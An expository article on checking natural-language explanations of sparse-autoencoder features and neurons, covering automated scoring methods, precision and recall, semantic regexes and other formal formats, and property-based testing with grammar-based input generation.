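# Testing feature explanations with inputs generated from the explanation

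## What is a feature explanation, and how is it usually scored?

A feature explanation is a short description of the inputs that make one internal unit of a neural network respond. Two examples are "text in Arabic script" and "the word *stop* after *don't*". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, produce millions of these descriptions, mostly by having one language model describe another's units.

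An explanation implies which texts a unit should respond to, including texts that nobody has yet run through the model. One can therefore test it by generating new texts, some that the explanation covers and some that it only just excludes, then running the model on all of them and checking whether the unit responds where it should. Researchers usually grade an explanation on texts they already have, so the case for generating new ones depends on what that grading can detect.

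### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron in the layer. Most neurons don't stand for a single thing that a person could name. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

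A likely reason is that the network represents more things than it has neurons, so that each thing is spread over several neurons and they overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes the list of activations *x* at one token and rewrites it as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)·*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)·*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each *f*(*x*) is a number, zero or positive, that measures how much of that direction is present. A direction together with its number is a feature, and the number is the feature's activation at that token. Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. An SAE is trained to have only a few features active (above zero) at any one token. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the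 basic form of the training objective as ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*f*(*x*)‖₁, where *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises total feature activation. Raising α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is only 25% where the feature is barely active, but 98% where its activation is above 5. Testing whether a feature "fires" on an input therefore requires a fixed threshold, and the feature fires if its highest activation on that input exceeds it. In the random examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, the Arabic feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired there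 instead.

Those percentages were unusually easy to get. Arabic script occupies known blocks of the Unicode character table, so a simple program can estimate which tokens belong to it. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature for that reason. Most features are more like "text about fantasy games", which no such program can detect, so a person or a model has to read the texts and judge whether they fit.

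### How the pipeline writes an explanation

Language models began to do the scoring in May 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Other groups soon applied the same procedure to SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) released an open-source version called Delphi with *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi the current standard for labelling features.

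Paulo and colleagues began by running the model over 10 million tokens of text and recording where each feature was active. Rare features are already a problem at this stage. In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features per layer never fired in the sample.

For each feature that fired often enough, the pipeline picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and marks the tokens on which the feature was active, along with the strength of each activation. It then prompts a language model to describe concisely what the marked tokens have in common. One feature fired in excerpts such as "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its explanation was "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", with an added note about return and reversal. Writing a million such explanations would cost about $200.

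Explanations written from only the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly tend to be short and specific, and to miss weaker activations. Sampling excerpts evenly across the range of activation strengths captures the weaker ones too, but sometimes produces a description too broad to be informative.

A second language model, the scorer, then gets the explanation and a new set of excerpts without the activations. The explanation's score measures how well the scorer predicts the feature's activity on those excerpts.

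### Simulation, detection and the fuzzing score

In simulation, the method OpenAI used in 2023, the scorer predicts the feature's activation at every single token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*, taken over all tokens *t* in all the excerpts:

*r* = Σ(*aₜ* − *ā*)(*pₜ* − *p̄*) / √( Σ(*aₜ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*pₜ* − *p̄*)² )

A perfect simulation gets 1 and an uninformative one gets about 0. Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant, leaves *r* unchanged, so the scorer has to predict the right pattern of activation but not the right scale. The excerpts are normally a mix of the feature's strongest examples and random text.

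Simulation is slow because the scorer has to produce a number for each token. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of the token-by-token version at $18,700 per 100,000 features with an open 70-billion-parameter scorer, compared with $588 for detection. In detection, the scorer gets a whole excerpt and only has to predict whether the feature fires anywhere in it.

For the fuzzing score, at $676, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens are the kind the explanation describes. EleutherAI, the research group that described the score in 2024, named it by analogy with fuzz testing, on the grounds that both methods expose specific weaknesses. Fuzz testing is the software practice of running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail, whereas the fuzzing score generates no inputs. In EleutherAI's early trials, the scorers were very bad at noticing wrongly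 marked examples, even though the wrong tokens were picked at random.

Detection and fuzzing both yield yes-or-no answers, which researchers usually summarize as balanced accuracy. This is the average of the scorer's accuracy on firing examples and its accuracy on non-firing examples, so guessing scores 0.5. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, computes its fuzzing score this way, using ten excerpts from each of ten bands of activation strength and 100 excerpts on which the feature did not fire.

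Fuzzing and detection scores take less compute than simulation and agree reasonably well with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against 700 excerpts, and the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. On that evidence, there is little reason to spend the extra compute on simulation. But none of the three correlations is high enough for a score to replace checking an explanation by hand.

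### Overclaims and omissions

A single score does not distinguish between the two ways an explanation can be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the stated concept. The error is an overclaim if the explanation covers an input on which the feature does not fire, and an omission if the feature fires on an input that the explanation does not cover.

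Precision and recall measure an explanation's overclaims and omissions. Precision is the share of tested inputs fitting the explanation that make the feature fire, so overclaims lower it. Recall is the share of inputs making the feature fire that fit the explanation, so omissions lower it.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) has a good case for trying this out: a feature that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has 1,000 excerpts and that *stop* occurs in 40 of them, 6 times after *don't*, 4 times after *can't* and 30 times elsewhere. The feature fires on 10 excerpts. Here is how two flawed explanations would fare:

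| | "the word *stop*" | "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, feature fires | 10 | 6 |
| Covered, feature silent (overclaim) | 30 | 0 |
| Not covered, feature fires (omission) | 0 | 4 |
| Not covered, feature silent | 960 | 990 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The explanation on the left is wrong about three quarters of the excerpts it covers. A scorer that applied both explanations perfectly would still give it a balanced accuracy of 0.98, against 0.80 for the one on the right, because its 30 mistakes are only about 3% of the 990 excerpts where the feature is inactive. Simulation has a similar weakness. The 2023 version gave "stop" a high score for this same feature, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* attributes this to the score depending disproportionately on recall.

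Human evaluations can be biased in the same way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that the common practice of asking people whether an explanation fits a unit's strongest examples measures only recall. Its example is an imagined neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has a recall of 1, the same as the correct explanation, "pet", although its precision is only 0.5. "Cat" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33.

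Many papers describe the feature and leave the explanation implicit, which can make their terms confusing. When Bricken and colleagues call the Arabic feature specific, they mean that most of the tokens it fires on are Arabic script. That share, 81%, is the recall of the explanation "Arabic script". The "al-" prefixes on which the feature doesn't fire are overclaims.

### What pipelines use in 2026

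Recent papers use the same three-step procedure with newer models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) used two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, which each wrote one-sentence descriptions and tested the other's. The models wrote and tested the descriptions on separate articles. Each test had up to 50 excerpts on which the feature was active and 50 random ones on which it was inactive, plus a harder set of up to 50 excerpts on which the feature was inactive but another with a similar direction was active. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote descriptions of at most 20 words from 10 documents, then predicted how strongly the feature had activated on each of 50 documents. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability* uses detection as the scorer in its standard command for Delphi.

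Some newer methods write the explanation without the example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates explanations by putting a feature's internal representation into words, and Neuronpedia reports that a model trained to describe activations can sometimes produce a reasonable label from only the feature's vector. These explanations still need to be checked against what the feature does.

It is unclear how far these scores can be trusted. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features of two models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of excerpts, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected every score more than the SAE's design did. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and SAE design for less than 7%. Paraphrasing an explanation, which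 should not affect its score, left simulation and detection scores fairly stable but changed fuzzing scores so much that only about a quarter of their variance reflected lasting differences between features. Chen adds that in some scoring sets, a rule can find the answer without using the explanation.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found a different problem when they reviewed 50 Delphi explanations by hand and judged that 19 had failed. Seven did not match the feature's range, seven described inputs when the feature was about the model's next word, three were unclear and two were false. Expert researchers then wrote careful explanations for 27 features, which averaged 58% on detection, against 85% for Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The expert noticed that the feature also fires in "thus far" and "to date" and included this, but that explanation scored 59%.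 The evidence is limited because it comes from one scoring model and 27 features, and some of the experts may simply have been wrong. Still, a score is a poor guide to which explanation is true if it drops when an explanation includes more of the cases a feature responds to.

Better scorers and cleaner excerpts would help with much of this, but they would not change where the excerpts come from. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that evidence about a feature's inputs typically comes from scanning a large corpus, and scoring draws on the same kind of text. The explanation "text in Arabic script" also predicts that the feature will activate on one Arabic letter in an English sentence, or on an Arabic word in the middle of computer code. If the sample has no such text, the explanation can get a perfect score without those predictions being tested. OpenAI warned in 2023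 that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

A feature with a high-scoring explanation can fail to fire even on texts similar to its own examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took 1,347 features whose explanations had scored at least 0.9 and had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's examples. Of these features, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

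## When can an explanation be read as a grammar?

To generate texts that an explanation covers, a tester has to know which texts those are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* proposes that an explanation *E* stands for a set of strings, written ⟦*E*⟧. "Years between 2000 and 2003" then stands for {"2000", "2001", "2002", "2003", "the year before 2002", …}. The claim to test is that for every input *q* in a test set,

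*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* ∈ ⟦*E*⟧,

where *a*(*q*) is the neuron's activation on *q*.

The set is usually infinite, because there are endless ways to refer to 2001. In practice the tester picks a finite part of it, such as the four numerals, and the result depends on that choice. Even using the four numerals involves a choice, since "between" sometimes excludes the endpoints. If the neuron doesn't activate on "2000", the explanation has an overclaim under the inclusive reading but not under the exclusive one. To write a grammar, the tester must make such choices before running the model.

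### Generating and recognising strings

A grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules that generates a set of strings, called its language. In a context-free grammar, each rule has a single symbol on its left, and one may replace that symbol with the right-hand side wherever it occurs. Take the feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and suppose that someone explains it with five rules:

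1. Phrase → Negation Ending
2. Negation → *don't*
3. Negation → *can't*
4. Ending → *stop*
5. Ending → *really* Ending

To generate a string, start with Phrase and apply rules until only words are left:

Phrase ⇒ Negation Ending ⇒ *can't* Ending ⇒ *can't really* Ending ⇒ *can't really stop*

Each use of rule 5 puts Ending back, so these five rules generate infinitely many phrases, including "don't really really stop". We recognise a string by finding a series of rules that produces it. No rule produces "start", so "don't really start" is outside the language.

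Testing an explanation requires both generation and recognition. Generation supplies members, the inputs on which the feature should fire. Recognition determines whether inputs from elsewhere are members. If the feature fires on a sentence in a corpus, only a recogniser can show whether the explanation omits it. A recogniser can also confirm that the explanation excludes a near-miss, an input made nearly identical to a member except for one small, known change. This check is needed because changing a word does not always take a phrase out of the language. Replacing "don't" in "don't stop" with "please" does, but replacing it with "can't" does not.

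### Why ordinary wording resists

One of the explanations that GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's 2023 project was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This could mean all sentence-ending punctuation, including question marks, or only periods. If the neuron does not fire on question marks, the broad reading is an overclaim and the narrow one predicts this correctly. If it does fire on them, the broad reading predicts this correctly and the narrow one has an omission. Testing question marks therefore cannot show whether the explanation is right until someone chooses a reading.

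More than 30% of the explanations in that dataset contain the phrase "related to", which is even vaguer. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could mean words that begin with those two letters, or every word with a negating prefix such as "un-" or "in-". Two careful people could interpret either explanation correctly and still build quite different test sets.

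In conversation, people would resolve an ambiguity by asking the speaker what they meant. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* considers restricting explanations to a less ambiguous fragment of English, but readers would need training to interpret it. The paper suggests that an existing formal notation, such as a programming language, may be the better choice.

### Semantic regexes

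Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a notation specifically for features. It borrows from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. They surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand and added a component when they kept meeting a pattern that the notation could not yet express. The result has three basic units and four ways to modify or combine them:

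| Component | Notation | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | Exactly this string | "a splash of color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Any form of the word | "a coloring book" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Any word or phrase in the category | "blue jeans" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | The inner pattern, but only in text about the subject | "a blue state", not "blue skies" |
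| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | One pattern directly after another | "7 p.m." |
| Alternation | Two patterns with a vertical bar between them | Either pattern | "and" or "or" |
| Optionality | `[:field color:]?` | The pattern or nothing | "a red rose" and "a daisy", in a pattern for flowers |

Larger patterns combine these. For example, `[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]` covers any two colours joined by either conjunction, such as "red and gold".

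The last three components translate directly into grammar rules. A sequence becomes a rule with two symbols on its right, an alternation becomes two rules for the same symbol, and an optional part becomes two rules, one with the part and one without. The notation has no equivalent of rule 5 above because it has no operator for unlimited repetition. A semantic regex built only from symbols therefore covers a finite list of phrases, which a program can print in full. For example, `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol can't:])[:symbol really:]?[:symbol stop:]` covers four phrases. Lexemes, fields and contexts are harder to turn into rules because they depend on what words mean.

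### How semantic regexes compare with English

A precise notation is of little use if it is too narrow to describe real features. Boggust and colleagues tested this on three sets of SAE features, one from GPT-2 Small and two from Gemma-2-2B, with 100 features per layer. GPT-4o-mini wrote a semantic regex for each feature from its ten strongest examples. It also wrote two English descriptions of each feature, one with OpenAI's 2023 method and one with Paulo and colleagues' method, and then acted as the judge in scoring all three.

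The paper's averages only partly support its conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as English. Clarity measures how well a feature's activation distinguishes between random texts and texts written from the description. On this metric, semantic regexes scored within 0.02 of the Paulo-style descriptions on all three sets (0.68 against 0.70 on GPT-2). But they were 5 to 7 points behind on detection and 12 to 19 points behind on purity, which measures how cleanly the judge's answers pick out the examples that activate the feature. They beat the OpenAI-style descriptions on clarity and detection.

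The judge may have misread the notation, since it was given only a short definition and a few examples, and the paper reports such errors. But when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini for 520 of the GPT-2 features, the purity gap only shrank from 13 points to 12. Clarity is the most relevant of these scores for the kind of test described here, because it comes from running the model on newly written text, and the notation barely lowers it.

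Semantic regexes are also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the Paulo-style descriptions and 55 for the OpenAI-style ones. To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues described five features per layer of GPT-2 five times each, from different samples of examples. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the OpenAI-style descriptions and 0.0% for the Paulo-style ones. Length probably explains some of the difference, since a long sentence can vary in more ways.

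Consistency matters because a different description means a different grammar, and so a different test of the same feature. Even with semantic regexes, the description changed about two thirds of the time. Some of those changes may be harmless, because two expressions can cover nearly the same strings. For example, `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` adds very little to `[:symbol German:]`.

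### Computed and judged membership

A program can check whether a text contains the symbol "stop" by comparing characters, which takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. The tester still has to settle a few conventions, such as whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also covers "Fruit". The notation doesn't specify this, and GPT-4o-mini handled it inconsistently.

Deciding whether "salmon", "rust" or "transparent" belongs to `[:field color:]` requires a person, a language model or a compiled list, because comparing characters is not enough. "Orange" also requires reading the rest of the sentence, since the word might mean the fruit. Contexts require judgment for the same reason. Lexemes require it only in some cases. A dictionary of word forms is enough for "colors" and "coloring", but whether "colorful" matches depends on what counts as a form of the word.

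A separate notation with a confusingly similar name makes the division explicit. Huang, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions*, take ordinary regular expressions and add a single operation, a yes-or-no query to an outside source called an oracle:

⟦*r* ∧ ⟨*q*⟩⟧ = { *w* ∈ ⟦*r*⟧ : oracle(*q*, *w*) = true }

A string *w* matches if it fits the ordinary pattern *r* and the oracle answers yes to the query *q* about it. The oracle can be a language model, a database or a script. One of the paper's examples looks for passwords left in source code. The pattern finds every quoted string, and a language model then checks whether each one looks like a password. The rest of the match is computed without the oracle.

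Judged membership adds work to a test, particularly when the tester is looking for omissions. A colour word could start and end anywhere in a text, so a text of *n* characters has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 stretches that might be one. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of oracle queries must grow with the square of the text's length. Even counting in whole tokens, a 32-token excerpt in Delphi's pipeline has 528 stretches. Real patterns rule out many of these, and Huang and colleagues' algorithm made 51% fewer queries than a simple baseline by checking the ordinary pattern first. Generated members take much less work because the tester knows where the colour word is and needs at most one judgement for each word.

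The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem than the cost, because they look like mistakes in the explanation. Suppose an explanation is exactly right, but 5 of every 100 test strings the judge accepts don't fit it. The feature doesn't activate on those five, so the explanation's measured precision is 0.95 instead of 1. A language model may also give different answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues turn off the model's random sampling and store its answers, which makes the judge more consistent but no more accurate.

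The error rate can be low for clear members. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases for each explanation and put each into a sentence, and a manual check found over 95% of the test sentences valid. Most of the errors involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handled badly because it processes tokens rather than letters. The paper used a regular-expression program for those explanations, and it makes sense elsewhere too to use a program for whatever can be computed and the judge only for the rest. Near-misses are likely to be harder than clear members because they are designed to be close to the edge of a category.

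An oracle can't produce members, because it only answers yes or no. To generate from a field, the tester needs a model to propose words or a fixed list, such as Colour → *red*, *blue*, *green* or *crimson*. With a fixed list, a program can compute membership. Someone still has to judge what belongs, but only once, when writing the list, and other people can inspect the list and object to it. The drawback is that the tester is then testing the list rather than the field. Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]`, written for a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. The test would show that this field is too broad if the list included "guitarist", but not if it contained only names.

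More of the test depends on the judge in a model's later layers. Boggust and colleagues generated semantic regexes for 1,000 features per layer and found that later layers needed more components and fields, but fewer lexemes.

### What other formats can generate and recognise

Some formats avoid the judge by using only exact tokens. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer language model. For each strong example, their program kept just enough text before the most active token to preserve at least half the activation, then blanked out the remaining tokens one by one to see which mattered. It replaced the important ones with likely substitutes and kept the variants that still activated the neuron strongly. Each path in the graph is a series of required tokens and wildcards, which match anything. The program recognises a text by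 starting at a token and working backwards along the paths. A tester could pick a path and fill in the wildcards to generate a text.

The graphs worked much better in early layers. On held-out examples, the average F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract concepts, which many different tokens can express. A format that specifies exact tokens can avoid the need for judgment only by leaving out such concepts.

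Wildcards allow gaps in a pattern, but they cannot express that something must be absent. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found that many features need rules with this kind of condition. They studied SAE features of attention heads, the components that compute, for each token, how much weight to give each earlier token. They analysed GPT-2 Small's parameters to extract "skip-gram" rules such as "*If* … *then*", which predicts that a feature fires on "then" if "If" came earlier. About 100 such rules described most features well.

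More than a quarter of first-layer features also had an absence rule. One feature fires on "com" if "://" came earlier, as it does in a web address, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. When Friedman and colleagues added a suppressing word to the front of texts that activated first-layer features, average activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy of the word. They also found a few counting rules, such as one for a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

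A grammar that describes only the phrase would miss conditions on the surrounding text. The tester normally puts each generated phrase into a sentence, called the carrier, before giving it to the model. If the carrier contains "twitter", the web-address feature may not activate, even on a phrase that fits the grammar. The explanation therefore has to include the condition that "twitter" is absent, and the tester has to check the whole input for it, including the carrier.

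Logical formulas can easily express absence, but they are poor at generating inputs. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) combined simple yes-or-no concepts with AND, OR and NOT to form explanations such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one vision neuron. Their program searched for the formula with the highest intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs that the formula covers and the neuron fires on, divided by the number for which at least one of these is true. Overclaims and omissions both lower IoU. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that the neuron detected sports fields in general, apart from football fields. Allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU for the vision neurons from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a loose fit.

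A formula can pick out the matching inputs in a labelled dataset, but it contains no instructions for making a new picture of a river that isn't blue. For pictures, people did the judging when they labelled the dataset. A later version, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), replaces the human annotations with a model's, so the model does the judging. For text, Mu and Andreas used an operator called NEIGHBORS, which covers the five words closest in meaning to a given word according to a table of word vectors. This rough computed substitute for a field needs no judge during the test, but the five nearest words may not be the ones a person would choose.

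Programs are the most expressive option. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python functions that take a sentence and predict an attention head's weights. They matched every head with the best program from a library of fewer than 1,000. The average overlap between predicted and actual weights was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, although the paper's appendix lists 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The best program had usually been written for a different head (95.8% of heads in GPT-2).

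Because the explanations are executable, Hayes and colleagues could also put them into the model in place of the real heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. This result is impressive for GPT-2 and Llama-3B, where the programs did better than deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly a quarter were gone, so success up to that point is weak evidence that the programs are right.

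These programs describe where a head attends, not when a feature fires. They take a sentence and return an attention pattern, so a tester who wants a sentence that produces a particular pattern has to search for one. The programs can also call spaCy, a language-processing library whose part-of-speech labels come from a trained model. A program that does this gives repeatable answers, but they depend partly on that model's predictions rather than entirely on explicit rules.

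| Format | Generating new inputs | Checking an input | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token graphs (Foote and colleagues) | Pick a path and fill in the wildcards | Follow the paths backwards | Computed |
| Skip-gram and absence rules (Friedman and colleagues) | Fill the gap without using a suppressing word | Look for the pair and for suppressing words | Computed if the rules name tokens |
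| Logical formulas (Mu and Andreas) | Only by filtering existing inputs | Evaluate the formula | Computed from words or existing labels |
| Semantic regexes (Boggust and colleagues) | Expand the pattern, with a list or model for each field | Match the pattern | Computed for symbols, judged for fields and contexts |
| Python programs (Hayes and colleagues) | Only by search | Run the program | Computed, sometimes with a trained tagger |

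### Features that respond to several unrelated things

Some units have no single description in any notation. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 vision neurons and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. In the token graphs, such neurons often show up as separate pieces, as in one graph with a piece for a Dutch phrase, another for a Swedish phrase and a third for variations on the English "a fun, over the top". SAEs are meant to reduce this problem but don't remove it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that explanations of SAE features still tend to be too broad and to ignore multiple meanings. They propose a format that builds an explanation from components.

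A grammar can represent two unrelated meanings by giving its starting symbol a rule for each. Boggust and colleagues, for example, describe one feature as `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. The measured precision of such a grammar can depend on how many members the tester samples from each alternative. If the clothing half is right and the "Ernest" half is completely wrong, precision is 0.90 when 90 of 100 generated members are about clothing, and 0.50 when 50 are. The tester should therefore sample each alternative separately and report a precision for each. The tester should also check near-misses against the whole grammar, because a small change to a member of one alternative can produce a member of another.

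With enough alternatives, an explanation becomes a list of examples. For one heavily mixed feature, GPT-4o-mini produced a long alternation that included "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, all under the context "syntax". Foote and colleagues tested a pure list as a baseline. They recorded each token in a neuron's training examples along with the five tokens before it, and predicted activity only where the same sequence recurred. In the first layer, this had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.13. Texts sampled from such a list are mostly ones on which the neuron is already known to fire, so the list would pass almost any test that uses texts generated from it, even though it misses most of what the neuron responds to.

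## How does software testing generate inputs from a grammar?

Once an explanation is written as a grammar, a tester can generate inputs from it with methods that software engineers have used for decades. The overall procedure is property-based testing, in which the tester states something that should hold for every input and then looks for an input where it doesn't. The tester uses grammar-based fuzzing to generate the inputs to try.

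### Properties and counterexamples

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced a testing tool for the programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a property, a statement that should be true of every input, and the tool tries it on 100 random inputs. One of their examples is about reversing lists. Reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order:

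reverse(*x* ++ *y*) = reverse(*y*) ++ reverse(*x*)

Here ++ joins two lists. The property passes all 100 tests. If the programmer forgets to swap the lists and writes reverse(*x*) ++ reverse(*y*) on the right, a single test can refute it. With *x* = [2] and *y* = [−2, 1], the left side is [1, −2, 2] and the right side is [2, 1, −2].

Many properties apply only to some inputs. For example, inserting a number into a list should leave it sorted if it was sorted before. The simplest way to test this is to generate lists at random and discard the unsorted ones. When Claessen and Hughes did this, 49% of the remaining lists were empty and 32% had one element, because a short random list is much more likely to be sorted than a long one. Only 19 of the 100 tests inserted a number into a longer list, and a faulty insertion program could easily pass the other 81. Claessen and Hughes therefore wrote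 a generator that produces only sorted lists.

Searching a corpus for texts that fit an explanation is similar to discarding unsorted lists, because the search will mostly find the simplest and most common texts that fit. The grammar in the previous section covers "don't" or "can't", followed by any number of "really"s, then "stop". A corpus might contain many examples of "don't stop" and none of "can't really really stop", but a generator can produce both.

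### Shrinking a counterexample

Random counterexamples tend to contain parts that aren't needed to trigger the fault. Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, show one with a 31-node tree, although a tree with one node is enough. Testing tools therefore shrink a counterexample before reporting it. They try smaller variants of the failing input, move to one that still fails, and repeat this until none of the variants fails.

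Suppose that the "don't stop" feature actually fires only when "stop" comes directly after the negation, so the grammar is wrong to allow "really". The generator produces "can't really really really stop" and the feature is silent. Shrinking could then go like this, if we count "don't" as simpler than "can't":

| Variant | Feature | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| "can't really really stop" | Silent | Moves to this variant |
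| "can't really stop" | Silent | Moves to this variant |
| "can't stop" | Fires | Rejects it |
| "don't really stop" | Silent | Moves to this variant |
| "don't stop" | Fires | Rejects it and stops |

The tool reports "don't really stop". Since the feature fires on "don't stop", the problem must be the word "really".

A tool that shrinks counterexamples by deleting words can produce an invalid one. Deleting the last word of the original counterexample leaves "can't really really really", and the feature doesn't activate on that either. The tool would accept this phrase as a smaller failure, even though the grammar doesn't cover it and the feature shouldn't activate on it.

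Hypothesis, a widely used Python testing library, avoids this by shrinking the random choices behind an input instead of the input itself. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) describes the method. In our example, let 0 stand for "don't" or "stop" and 1 for "can't" or "really". The original counterexample is then 11110. The library searches for shorter sequences that still produce a failure and, among those of equal length, chooses the one that comes first in dictionary order. It ends at 010, which is "don't really stop". The generator could have produced every phrase the library tries, so every phrase is a member. In one of the paper's examples, the library reduced a tree described by 25 binary choices to one described by seven.

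Both methods can miss the smallest counterexample, because they can get stuck at a failing input whose variants all pass. Keles and colleagues compared three Haskell tools in 2026. QuickCheck, which shrinks the input directly, was usually faster than the two tools that shrink the choices, and its final counterexamples were competitive with theirs. The reason to shrink the choices when testing an explanation is therefore to keep the inputs valid.

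### Expanding rules at random

Grammar-based fuzzing expands a grammar's rules as in the previous section, but picks each rule at random. Engineers use it mainly on programs with strict input formats, such as compilers. A fuzzer that changes characters without regard to the format produces mostly malformed files, which a compiler rejects before most of the compiler's own code runs. Grammarinator, a current tool that Hodován and Kiss describe in *Grammar-Aware Coverage-Guided Fuzzing with Grammarinator and AFL++*, turns each rule of a grammar into a small Python function that generates text.

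Random expansion can go on forever. Take a grammar with two rules:

- *S* → *a S S*, chosen with probability *p*
- *S* → *b*, chosen with probability 1 − *p*

Each use of the first rule adds one to the number of *S*s waiting to be expanded, and each use of the second subtracts one. The average change per step is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so the number tends to grow when *p* is above one half.

We can calculate the probability *q* that generation ever finishes. Either the generator picks *b* at once, or it picks *a S S* and both of the new *S*s must finish independently:

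*q* = (1 − *p*) + *pq*²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. To see which one applies, let *qₙ* be the probability of finishing within *n* levels of expansion. Then *q*₀ = 0 and *qₙ*₊₁ = (1 − *p*) + *pqₙ*². These values rise from zero and level off at the smaller solution, so generation finishes with probability 1 if *p* is at most one half, and with probability (1 − *p*)/*p* otherwise. Claessen and Hughes give an example with *p* = 2/3, a tree generator that branches twice as often as it stops and so has only a 50% chance of finishing.

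Keeping *p* below one half solves the problem, but the strings can still be very long. Each rule adds one letter, so the average length *L* satisfies *L* = 1 + 2*pL*, which gives *L* = 1/(1 − 2*p*). The average is 5 letters at *p* = 0.4 and 50 at *p* = 0.49. At *p* = 0.5 the average is infinite, even though every run finishes.

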